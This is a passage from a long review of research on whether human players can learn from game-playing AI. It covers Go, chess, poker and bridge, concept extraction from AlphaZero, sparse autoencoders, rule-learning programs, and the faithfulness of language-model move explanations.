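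Players study such questions with solvers. A player enters the shared cards, a range of possible hands for each side and the permitted bet sizes, and the solver returns how often to take each action with each hand and what each action is worth. The player can change one thing, such as giving the opponent more strong hands, and see whether the overbets disappear. This can lead to a principle that applies to other hands, but the player has to think of the principle and test it.

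A player can also just memorize the frequencies, though some of them, like those in DeepStack's opening table, are artifacts of the calculation. People also can't balance as many bet sizes as a program, so a player can learn a great deal from a solver and still play quite differently from it.

### Would explanations have helped?

Shin and colleagues (2020) come closest to answering this for Go. After March 2016, players could study AlphaGo's moves, including 50 games against itself that DeepMind released in May 2017. From October 2017, they could also use Leela Zero with tools such as Lizzie, which show win probabilities and expected continuations, including for moves that players choose themselves. Professional play hardly changed while players had only AlphaGo's moves, but clearly improved after these tools became available. The researchers conclude that players learned once they could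 observe the program's reasoning instead of only its actions, and that this shows the importance of explainable AI.

Their evidence suggests that the tools helped professionals improve. What they call reasoning consists of win probabilities and lines of play, without general reasons for the moves, so the professionals were left to work out the reasons themselves. This counts against the claim that people can learn from a program only if it explains its moves.

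The study also can't show which feature of the tools mattered. Players had only a limited set of AlphaGo's games, whereas they could use Leela Zero to analyze any position, including their own mistakes. They had also had more time to absorb the new ideas by the second period. The comparison with players in the army gives an imprecise estimate for the first period, an improvement of 0.08 points with a standard error of 0.13. The true effect could have been as large as the 0.28 points found later, so AlphaGo's moves may have taught players something even without explanations. Choi and colleagues also date the improvement from February 2017, eight months before Leela Zero.

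Professionals debated AlphaGo's moves heatedly and could not agree on the reasons for them. But Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, sounded satisfied without explanations. In interviews that Choi and colleagues quote, he said that his new way of learning was to understand the win probability of each move. Players used to replay a game together and discuss where it went wrong, and he said that programs had made this "almost meaningless". If a player's chance of winning falls from 60% to 40% after a move, everyone can see that the move was a mistake.

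Lee Sedol was less happy. He told MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art, according to a thread on the forum TalkChess, *Article* by smatovic (2026). His objection is about the purpose of the game, and players could share it even if copying made them stronger.

A fall from 60% to 40% also doesn't show what kind of mistake the player made. The player may have moved in the wrong part of the board, or had the right idea one turn too late. Shin Jin-seo can probably tell, but a weaker player who can't may make the same mistake in a different position. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues found that AI had more influence on the creation of new knowledge among highly skilled players. They attribute this to the lack of explanations, which leaves interpretation to those with enough expertise.

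Although this seems to conflict with the earlier finding that weaker professionals improved slightly more, both could be true, because adopting a good move takes less understanding than developing a new pattern. Even the weakest professionals are experts, so these studies provide no evidence about beginners, who have fewer concepts for interpreting a program's numbers and might benefit most from an explanation.

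None of these studies isolates the effect of explanations. To do that, researchers could give two groups of players the same positions and KataGo output, explain the reasons to only one group, and then test both groups on new positions without the program. This would be close to Michie's test for an ultra-strong learner, except that both groups could study the program's variations. If the explanations included a principle that applies to new positions, the group that received them should do better on positions without the familiar shapes.

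## Can concepts be taken out of a network and taught to experts?

DeepMind researchers have run part of such an experiment with four of the world's best chess players. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's chess network that human players don't appear to use, and tested whether the grandmasters could learn them. Their study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), first appeared as a preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

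Schut and colleagues had no labels for such concepts, so they could not use probes. Instead, they started from the lines of play AlphaZero prefers and looked for something in the network's activations that distinguishes those lines.

### From a line of play to a concept vector

When AlphaZero searches a position, it chooses one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assume that the chosen line has a purpose, such as making the pieces more active, and that this purpose corresponds to a direction in the activations of some layer. A concept vector v represents that direction with a weight for each activation in the layer. To measure how strongly the concept is present in a position, they multiply each of the position's activations z by its weight and add up the products, which is written v · z.

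The concept should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along a rejected one. The vector therefore has to satisfy

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for those t moves into the rejected line. Many vectors meet these conditions. The researchers take the one whose weights have the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which leaves most of the weights at zero.

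Suppose a layer had only three activations. After one move, they are (2, 1, 0) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 0) in the rejected line. After two moves, they are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). Suppose the chosen line has to score at least 1 more than the rejected line each time, since without a margin a vector of zeros would meet the conditions. The solution is then v = (1, 0, 0), because the first activation alone separates the lines by 1 and then by 2.

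AlphaZero's layers have up to 16,384 activations, so a vector can easily fit one position by accident. To make this less likely, Schut and colleagues added conditions from rejected lines that branch off from later moves in the chosen line. They left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them is arbitrary. For plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

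Schut and colleagues searched two late layers of AlphaZero's network, 19 and 23. In layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and positions from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857. They take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain additional concepts. The evidence is weak because the network trained on AlphaZero's own games and may separate those positions more finely for that reason alone, and because an extra direction need not represent useful knowledge. Lomasov and colleagues found that probes for human concepts reached up to 85% accuracy in early layers of another chess network but only 50–65% in deeper ones. This also fits the idea that late layers contain unfamiliar concepts, though linear probes may just work less well there.

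### Which concepts the researchers kept

Many of the vectors represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position. To focus on what AlphaZero had learned late in training, Schut and colleagues used positions in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. At that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught. For each vector, they collected more positions in which it separated the chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's first choice in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

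After 50 passes through a small set of examples of a surviving concept, the student did as well on new examples as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. It also did better than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But training on a concept's examples also improved play in random positions more than training on random positions did. The examples may therefore have been good training material in general, in addition to whatever they taught about the concept.

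The last filter was for novelty. The researchers computed the main directions in the activations for AlphaZero's games and for human games, then approximated each concept vector using the first k directions from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. At these rates, 24 out of 1,000 candidates would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty filter.

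Passing the novelty filter shows only that a concept's vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, which is partly to be expected because the vectors came from AlphaZero's play. The concept may still appear in human games. The filter also can't detect concepts that grandmasters know but rarely get to use.

### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters are in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all hold or have held a world championship title. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with the continuations that AlphaZero's search had chosen. Finally they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the two tests and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

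| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but 6 of 16 and 7 of 15 differ by 9.

All four improved, but the numbers are small. For a player who had 12 puzzles, solving one more adds about eight percentage points, so the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. Across the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12 and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because any 13 whole-number changes with the same average and the same split between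 gains and losses have a standard error of at least 0.3. If the lessons had no effect and each of the ten concepts with a changed score was equally likely to go up or down, eight or more would go up in about 5% of such experiments. The improvement is probably more than luck, but its size is very uncertain.

### What else could explain the gain

The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether the players learned the concepts or just got used to the test. After seeing 12 of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster knows that the answer is often a quiet or unnatural move, and could solve more puzzles just by looking harder for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players are less susceptible to it, because they routinely look for ideas that aren't obvious. This reply is less convincing given that the first player, one of the best in the world,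 initially solved none of 12 puzzles and so may well have been looking for the wrong kind of move.

The researchers could have checked this by also testing each player on concepts that only the other players had studied. If a player improved as much on those, the gain would have come from general practice. They made a similar comparison for the student network by training it on random positions. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a controlled experiment on forks and pins in which some less advanced chess learners received useful explanations, others received placebo explanations and others received none.

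Another problem is that the test measured agreement with AlphaZero, since a puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster who chose an equally good move would have failed the puzzle, and one who had learned to imitate AlphaZero's style would have scored better. This hardly matters in some puzzles, where AlphaZero's plan is clearly better than the alternatives, but the published results don't show how many of these there were.

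The concept vectors also affected the lessons only indirectly, by determining which positions were grouped together. The players saw positions and lines of play, which Go professionals can also get from Leela Zero, but never a vector or a description of one. To find out whether the vectors helped, researchers would have to teach a second group with an equal number of difficult AlphaZero positions chosen without them. If both groups improved equally, the conclusion would be that grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero's moves, which is much less surprising.

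### What the grandmasters understood

According to Schut and colleagues, the grandmasters' comments showed that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. The players called the ideas clever and new, but also very complicated. For one concept that the researchers describe in detail, a grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward.

In one of these puzzles the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, then retreats it to e3 after Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6. This detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth much less. The sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but loses otherwise.

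In another puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2, preparing to sacrifice a pawn on b4 and open the position near White's own king. The grandmaster had missed the move, but afterward explained that it stops a Black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn on f4 and will be useful if White later plays b4, a plan they called "not natural".

These are good explanations of individual moves, and they use only ideas that chess players already had. It is much less clear what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of the pieces. Much of good chess fits that description, and they admit that it may not capture the concept fully. They also computed how the concept relates to known ones and found links to gaining space and to recapturing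 pieces, but neither link would help a player decide when to put a bishop on g5.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that the experiment shows AlphaZero's concepts are alien but learnable, and that people need new words for them. But a new word helps only if people agree about which positions it applies to. Nobody has tested whether the grandmasters could sort new positions by concept, which would be a better test of whether they had learned distinct concepts than solving more puzzles. A very general description, such as the paper's example that AlphaZero will give up material for a positional advantage, is easy to understand but doesn't predict when AlphaZero will do so.

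Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero and grandmasters differ mainly in how they apply familiar concepts. AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. If this view is right, the grandmasters may have learned to distrust certain habits, such as attacking whenever their pieces are well placed to do so. That would be valuable, but it is closer to better judgment than to a principle one player could state to another.

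### How a sparse autoencoder works

Schut and colleagues looked for one concept at a time, starting from a line of play. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to split all of a layer's activations into separate features at once, without labels. It is one way to handle superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer. If the middle layer is small, the network has to compress the input. A sparse autoencoder usually has a middle layer larger than its input, but training allows only a few of its units to be active at once. As *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) sets it out, the autoencoder approximates the activations x as

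x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b.

Each d is the direction that belongs to one feature, each f is the strength of that feature in the current position and can't be negative, and b is a constant. Training minimizes

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),

where a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features.

In the earlier example, a Go network stores three concepts in two units, with a cut at (1, 0), a ladder at (−0.5, 0.87) and a ko at (−0.5, −0.87). If the board contains one cut and one ladder, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). But 1.5 cuts, 1.5 ladders and 0.5 kos give the same activations, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The penalty is 2λ for the first combination and 3.5λ for the second, so training favors the first, which is correct. When the board contains all three concepts, however, the activations are zero, and no autoencoder can recover the concepts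 from them.

The autoencoder also doesn't name its features, so a researcher usually looks at the positions where a feature is most active and tries to see what they have in common. *Position* (2025), a paper about using sparse autoencoders for discovery, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. By that standard, the feature must also be inactive when the concept is absent, so a few striking examples are not enough to show that it is interpretable.

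### Features in Leela Chess Zero

Poupart, who found the features for rook threats and piece safety in Leela Chess Zero, trained his autoencoder on lines of play from 200,000 positions in computer chess games. He generated these lines from the network's outputs, without a full tree search. The autoencoder split 256 activations into 2,048 features, about 73 of which were active at a time. The features accounted for 81% of the variation in the activations, so anything represented in the remaining 19% was lost.

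To find features related to planning, he gave the autoencoder the starting position together with a later position from either the better line or a worse one. Training pushed one group of features to have the same values for both lines and another group to be active for at most one of them. The second group should then contain whatever distinguishes a good plan from a bad one.

Poupart named features by looking at the 16 samples that activated them most, and he says he picked the examples he presents by hand. For the rook feature, one board has a Black rook that should give check, and another has a White rook that should capture a knight. The label "rook threat" fits both, but rooks threaten something in a great many chess positions, so a person could find that theme in many sets of 16 boards. A stricter check would be to write code that detects rook threats and count how often the feature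 is active on new boards with and without such threats.

Poupart himself checked the features as a whole by training a classifier to decide from them whether a position came from the better or the worse line. When it assigned a position to the better line, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing if the two kinds were equally common. The features meant to distinguish the lines did only slightly better than the shared ones, at 57.5% against 54.1%, although Poupart's text says the shared ones did better. Besides the features that were too specific, some were too general to explain a plan, such as one mostly active on the corner square a1.

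Poupart did not test whether changing the features would change the network's moves, or whether players could learn from the features. His results show that a person can describe some of the features an autoencoder produces from a strong chess network, but not that the descriptions are accurate or that the features explain Leela's plans.

Later studies of other chess networks improve on parts of this procedure. *Chessformer* (2026) applies a related tool, a transcoder, to a network called Maia-3. A transcoder learns to reproduce what part of a network computes from its input, rather than the input itself. The researchers annotated the first 20 features in each layer. Because the features are in arbitrary order, this is a fairer sample than examples picked by hand. They judged the features highly interpretable and could trace each one to particular squares.

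*Playing Dumb* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders for Maia-2, a network that imitates human players at different skill levels. The larger one split 1,024 activations into 16,384 features. The researchers measured how well single features matched 93 labeled chess concepts, which is more objective than judging features by looking at boards. But with so many features, some will match a concept by chance, so a match needs to be confirmed on new positions. The researchers also steered the network with features, which can provide evidence that the network uses them. Because Maia-2 learned to imitate people, though, its features are unlikely to contain much that people don't know.

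### Replications, and the step to Go and poker

Schut and colleagues call their grandmaster experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions require a larger study. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication, or a controlled trial of concepts extracted from a game network. Others still cite the result as though it were established. For example, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes it as finding machine-specific concepts that people can learn.

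DeepMind has published all the puzzles, so other researchers could repeat the lessons with a control group. They can't repeat the work of extracting the concepts, because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, but they could try the same method on Leela Chess Zero.

The method should work for Go too, since it needs only a network and a tree search, and KataGo has both. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) studies both games, and Zhou and colleagues extracted patterns of stones from KataGo. But no one appears to have run a Go version of the experiment with the grandmasters.

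Researchers who tried this method in Go would have to guard against teaching players the program's mistakes. Neither of Schut and colleagues' filters checks whether a concept is correct. The student network only has to imitate its teacher, so it could learn an error as easily as an insight, and the novelty filter may even select for errors that people don't make. Applying the method to the 2022 version of KataGo might have produced the false concept that ring-shaped groups are always safe. Researchers could catch some of these errors by training an attacker to beat players or programs that use the new concept.

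Poker would need a different method. AlphaZero chooses one line and rejects others, but DeepStack may bet with a certain hand 40% of the time and check otherwise, so it rejects neither action. Researchers could instead compare situations in which a solver often overbets with similar ones in which it doesn't, and look for a direction in a network's activations that separates them. They could then test whether professionals who studied the examples overbet at better frequencies in new situations. No such study appears to exist. In the closest research, Kamel and colleagues probed a poker network for concepts they had already defined, and did not try to teach them to anyone.

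## Can a program state a winning strategy in rules or in words?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts saw positions and moves, but nobody could tell them clearly what they were learning. Other researchers have tried to put strategies into rules or words without examining the inside of a game-playing network. Some build programs that learn rules instead of weights, some fit simple rules to strategies already computed by a program, and some train language models to explain moves in ordinary sentences.

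### Programs that learn rules

*Machine Discovery of Comprehensible Strategies for Simple Games Using Meta-interpretive Learning* (Muggleton and Hocquette, 2019) criticizes deep learning systems for games such as Go because they learn strategies that nobody can communicate to human players. The paper's program, MIGO, writes its strategy as logical rules. It starts with a human beginner's knowledge of which moves are legal and what counts as a win or a draw.

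MIGO learns tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, starting from positions in which each side has already made a move. A player who gives up a winning position against such an opponent can't regain it, so whenever MIGO wins, all its moves must have been correct. It uses these moves as examples to learn a rule for winning in one move, then builds the rules for longer wins on that rule. In English, its rule for a win in two is that a move wins if the opponent then can't win immediately and has no reply that stops the player from winning on the next turn.

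Any tic-tac-toe player would recognize this as a double threat. The rule is correct, and it is also the real reason for the move, because MIGO chooses its moves by running the rule. The rule also applies to other games. After learning tic-tac-toe, MIGO was faster at learning a 4-by-4 version of Hexapawn, a small game played with chess pawns.

But to apply the rule, a player has to try every reply to check that the opponent has no good one, so the rule is a short description of tree search. When the Hexapawn board grew from 3 by 3 squares to 4 by 4, the average time for one round of learning rose from 0.003 seconds to 3.9 seconds. In Go, such a rule would mostly be as impractical as the short version of OmegaGo. MIGO also needs a perfect opponent to learn from, and none exists for Go.

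Muggleton and Hocquette call MIGO's rules relatively easy to comprehend, but they left it to later work to test this on people.

### When an explanation does harm

Ai and colleagues ran such a test with a related program, MIPlain. They gave it one more concept, the pair, which is two marks by one player on a line whose third square is empty. The rule for a win in two is then to make a move that gives the player two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. A player can check this by looking at the board, without trying any replies. The longer rule for a win in three is to create exactly one pair, which the opponent must block, so that the position after the block allows a win in two.

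Most adults already play tic-tac-toe well, so the researchers disguised it as the "Island Game". Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and they win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in tic-tac-toe.

Participants answered 15 questions, studied nine training positions with the correct answers, and then answered rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15 questions. During training, one group also saw MIPlain's explanations, as text and as highlighting on the board. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 people recruited online, chosen because their first scores were close to the average.

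The group given explanations did better afterward on wins in two moves than the group without them (p = 0.028), but its performance on wins in three fell (p = 0.005). The explanations made no clear difference for wins in one. They also had no consistent effect in earlier trials with ordinary tic-tac-toe. The researchers think the adults had little room to improve and the schoolchildren had too much to take in.

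They explain the results by what they call a cognitive window. An explanation helps only if people can take in the whole rule and applying it is easier than solving the problem directly. The rule for a win in one move fails the second condition, because it amounts to looking for a winning move, which people do anyway. The rule for a win in three moves fails the first. It has seven parts, while the participants' own descriptions of their strategies suggested a limit of two parts for the online group and four for a small group of students. Someone who remembers to create a pair but forgets what has to follow may well play worse than someone who never saw the rule.

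This account is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The researchers estimated the limits from the same people whose results the limits are supposed to explain, and they had only three rules to compare. The harm is also better established than the benefit. A common correction for testing three kinds of position would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harm would remain significant.

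Participants who improved often couldn't state the rule. Online participants who had seen explanations gave 37 written answers about wins in two moves, and only two of these described the strategy well. Among participants who had not seen explanations, one of 33 answers did. The researchers asked mainly about moves that participants had got wrong or hesitated over, so these numbers probably understate what people understood.

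Some advice in Go seems to be both short and useful. For example, the rule that a group with two eyes is safe saves a player from reading out every possible attack. But a seven-part rule about when to invade a corner might leave a student worse off than no rule, even if every part were true.

### A bridge program built to explain itself

The French company NukkAI tried to combine readable rules with expert play in bridge, a card game with hidden cards. Its program NooK uses both hand-written knowledge and machine learning. In Paris in March 2022, NooK and eight world champions played the same cards against the same computer opponents, and NooK beat the champions in 67 of 80 sets of deals.

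NukkAI describes NooK as a "white box" that can explain its decisions in terms people understand, but no published trial appears to have tested whether the explanations are correct or whether players learn from them. In the match, NooK played out the cards but did not bid. Explanations matter most in bidding, because the rules of bridge entitle opponents to know what a partnership's bids mean.

### Rules fitted to poker solutions

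Computers can solve very small versions of poker exactly, so researchers have correct strategies to summarize. In *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016) looked for rules that a person could remember. In their game, each of two players puts 50 cents into the pot and receives one card from a deck numbered 1 to 10. The first player can bet up to $3 in ten-cent steps, and the second can only call or fold. The higher card wins.

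The equilibrium strategy depends on how likely each player is to hold each card. The researchers generated 100,000 random sets of these probabilities and solved the game for each. They used 80,000 of the solutions to train and test decision trees, which predict a bet through a series of yes-or-no questions. They derived two rules from a tree with four levels of questions.

Under the 80-20 Rule, a player should check, or bet very little, with a hand that beats between 20% and 80% of the hands the opponent might hold. Players can see why, since the opponent will mostly fold worse hands and call with better ones if the bet is large. Under the All-In Rule, a player should bet everything with a hand that beats 95% of the opponent's possible hands, provided that at least 10% of those hands are strong.

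Deeper trees matched the equilibrium bets better, but the number of branches grew exponentially. Ganzfried and Yusuf did not measure how much an opponent could win from someone who follows the two rules, but their worked examples allow a partial check of the rules against equilibrium play. When every card is equally likely, the equilibrium strategy is to check with cards 3 to 6, bet 10 cents with a 7 and 30 cents with an 8, which roughly fits the 80-20 Rule. With a 10, the equilibrium bet is $1.80, but the All-In Rule calls for $3.

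In another example, the first player has either a 10 or a 1, with equal probability, and the second player always has a medium card. Going all-in with every 10 is now correct, but the All-In Rule doesn't apply because the opponent never has a strong hand.

The two rules also leave out bluffing. In this second example, the equilibrium strategy is to go all-in with every 10 and with 75% of the 1s. Each bet is then worth the whole $1 pot, as in the earlier overbet example, so the first player wins 87.5 cents on average. A player who bets only the 10s wins an average of 50 cents, because the opponent can fold every time. Ganzfried and Yusuf acknowledge that a strategy built one hand at a time could be unbalanced and easy to exploit.

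A later rule deals with calling. In the earlier bluffing example, a player facing a bet B into a pot P had to call with probability M = P / (P + B) to make bluffs unprofitable. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, found that the equilibrium strategy often calls less than this when the bettor has the better range. They measure the bettor's advantage R as the probability of having the higher card, plus half the probability of a tie. Their rule is to call with a share of hands equal to the smaller of

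M and M − 0.5R + 0.25.

If the bettor bets the pot and has an advantage of 0.8, M is 0.5 and the player should call with 35% of hands. The table compares this rule with simpler and more complicated ones, using 100,000 solved games for each of three bet sizes. The last column is the square root of the published error, in percentage points of calling frequency.

| How often to call | Mean squared error | Typical error |
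|---|---|---|
| M, ignoring the bettor's advantage | 0.0086 | 9 |
| The smaller of M and M − 0.5R + 0.25 | 0.0032 | 6 |
| The same, but 1 − R when R is above 0.75 | 0.0024 | 5 |
| A formula with six fitted numbers | 0.0015 | 4 |

Ganzfried and Chiswick emphasize that their rule cuts the squared error by more than 60%, but the typical error falls by only about 40%. The rule also fails at the extreme where the bettor always has the higher card. Every call then loses, but a player following the rule would still call a pot-sized bet a quarter of the time. The version with the extra condition fixes this but is harder to remember.

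These figures show unusually clearly how much accuracy a short rule loses, though only for a game with ten cards and no raises. An error in calling frequency also doesn't show how many chips a player would lose. At a real table, the player would first have to estimate R, which requires knowing both ranges fairly well.

The rules summarize solutions to a small game rather than the play of DeepStack or Libratus, so they can't be used to predict what those programs will do. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) proposes another form of strategy for people to use but leaves experiments on human players to future work.

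### Chess reasoning written by a language model

A language model, like the commenting network that Lipton described, can explain any move without giving the real reason for it. An explanation is called faithful if it gives the real reason, but an unfaithful one can still be correct about the position. Suppose a model plays a Go move because similar positions in its training data contained that move, and then writes that the move threatens a weak group. If the group is weak, a student can learn from the comment. But the comment won't help anyone predict what the model will play when no weak group is on the board.

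In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to turn a chess engine's judgment into written reasoning. They used the engine Stockfish to find the best line of play for each of about 40,000 puzzles. They gave each line, with the puzzle's theme and difficulty, to Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash and instructed it to write a short analysis, pretending not to know the answer and arriving at it as a human solver might. They then trained a much smaller language model, C1, on these analyses, and trained it further with a reward for choosing the correct first move.

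C1 solved 48.1% of 900 test puzzles, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3 Flash without help and 76.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5. C1's score was still far below Stockfish's. Its answers averaged 178 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 12,000 for GPT-5.

Tang and colleagues describe C1's explanations as faithful, but they scored only the first move. A correct move with a false explanation counted as a success, and the reward in the second stage of training didn't depend on the explanation either. Tang and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning doesn't capture the real logic of harder puzzles. The second stage raised C1's score on beginners' puzzles from 51% to 65%, but its score on expert puzzles fell from 26% to 22%.

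The explanations also can't contain Stockfish's full reasons, because the researchers gave Gemini only Stockfish's preferred line, not the many it rejected. In a smaller trial, they gave Gemini several candidate lines for each puzzle, and the student trained on those explanations solved 17.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 20.1% when Gemini had only the preferred line. They attribute the drop to noise from the additional lines. Leaving out the instruction to pretend reduced the score even more, to 16.3%. The best student was therefore trained on invented stories of how someone might have found the move.

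### Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

If an explanation contains the reason for a move, a reader should be able to work out the move from it. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, used this idea to test language models' explanations for 200 chess endgame puzzles. The moves were easy to recover from the full explanations. Without explicit hints about the move, the explanations helped only slightly more than the board alone, and how much they helped depended on which model read them.

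Removing the hints may also remove part of a real reason, since it is hard to explain a rook check without mentioning the rook or the square. But the explanations were evidently informative mostly because they gave away the answer.

Parfenova also found that the text can affect the choice of move. When she gave a model a plausible explanation from a different puzzle, it assigned a lower probability to the correct move. Written reasoning may therefore be part of how the model reaches a decision, and irrelevant reasoning can mislead it. Familiar endgame themes in an explanation made the model's move easier to recover, but didn't reliably make the move better.

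Newer work sets higher standards for explanations but doesn't necessarily test whether they give the model's actual reason for choosing a move. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) requires an explanation to recommend a good move, support it with sound variations and discuss it in coherent prose with few false statements. An explanation could meet all three requirements without giving the model's reason. That may not matter much to a student, because sound variations are useful either way.

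Commentators usually describe moves that someone else chose. *GameCommBench* (2026), a benchmark for chess and Go commentary, tells models to use authentic terminology and the emotive language of human commentators, and not to invent facts. Even a model that follows these instructions can't report why KataGo or a professional chose a move.

Some researchers have tried to connect written commentary to the network that plays the game. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) extracts concepts from an expert chess model and uses them to guide the commentary. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), a language model writes longer comments when internal signals related to king safety or pawn structure change sharply, and only a clause about routine moves. This partly connects the text to the network, but a change in king safety may accompany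 a move without being the reason for it.

### A Go player that talks

LoGos, the most ambitious language model for Go, was trained first on a mixture of Go expertise and general written reasoning, and then by reinforcement learning. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), the paper that describes it, claims that LoGos plays about as well as human professionals. If so, a program that discusses its moves in ordinary language is now much stronger than most Go players, though still weaker than KataGo.

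Its explanations are much less reliable than this claim suggests. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a fine-tuned version of LoGos on two basic terms. A move is atari if it leaves the opponent's stones with one liberty, so that they can be captured on the next turn. It keeps sente, the initiative, if the opponent has to respond. When the researchers made small changes to the board that should change whether a term applies, the model did not reliably change its judgment. It also recognized the terms less accurately when the groups of stones were larger.

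A beginner can identify atari by counting a group's liberties, however many stones the group has. The model's errors therefore suggest that it has learned when people tend to use the word rather than what the word means. The model was a fine-tuned version of LoGos, and the original might do better or worse. But *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* also notes that earlier work on Go language models found good moves accompanied by inaccurate explanations and misused terms.

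Programs could catch some of these mistakes. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) combines reviews from the Go Teaching Ladder, which Tomlin and colleagues also used, with KataGo's analysis of about 69,000 positions. For example, a program can check a comment that White will get the upper right corner against KataGo's ownership prediction for those points.

Checking comments against KataGo's output would make false statements less common, but it could not test claims that a move is heavy or has good shape, because KataGo has no output for either. The checks would also repeat KataGo's errors, such as those about ring-shaped groups. They test only whether a comment is correct about the position, not whether it explains the model's choice.

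### Strength, brevity and truth

The methods all have trouble producing explanations that are short, true and sufficient for playing well. MIGO's rules meet all three conditions in tic-tac-toe, but only because the game is small enough for a player to search to the end. In Ganzfried and Chiswick's poker game, each improvement in accuracy made the rule longer. In Go, a complete record of KataGo's search would describe the program accurately but be far too long to read. A single sentence about a weak group can be true without helping a player choose between five moves that all protect it.

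The gap between playing well and talking about the game has narrowed considerably. In 2019, MIGO could state its strategy only for games simple enough for children to master. LoGos reasons in words, and its developers now claim it plays at professional strength. There is much less evidence of progress in explaining play truthfully. LoGos's fine-tuned version misjudged atari, and Parfenova's results suggest that explanations of chess moves often contain little of the reason for the move once the move itself is removed.

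Researchers could measure progress by changing the board so that a model's stated reason for a move no longer holds. If the model's explanation is that a group is in atari, they could give the group an extra liberty and keep the rest of the position as similar as possible. If the reason was real, the model should usually rate the move lower. If it plays the same move with equal confidence and only its explanation changes, the original explanation was probably not why it chose the move.
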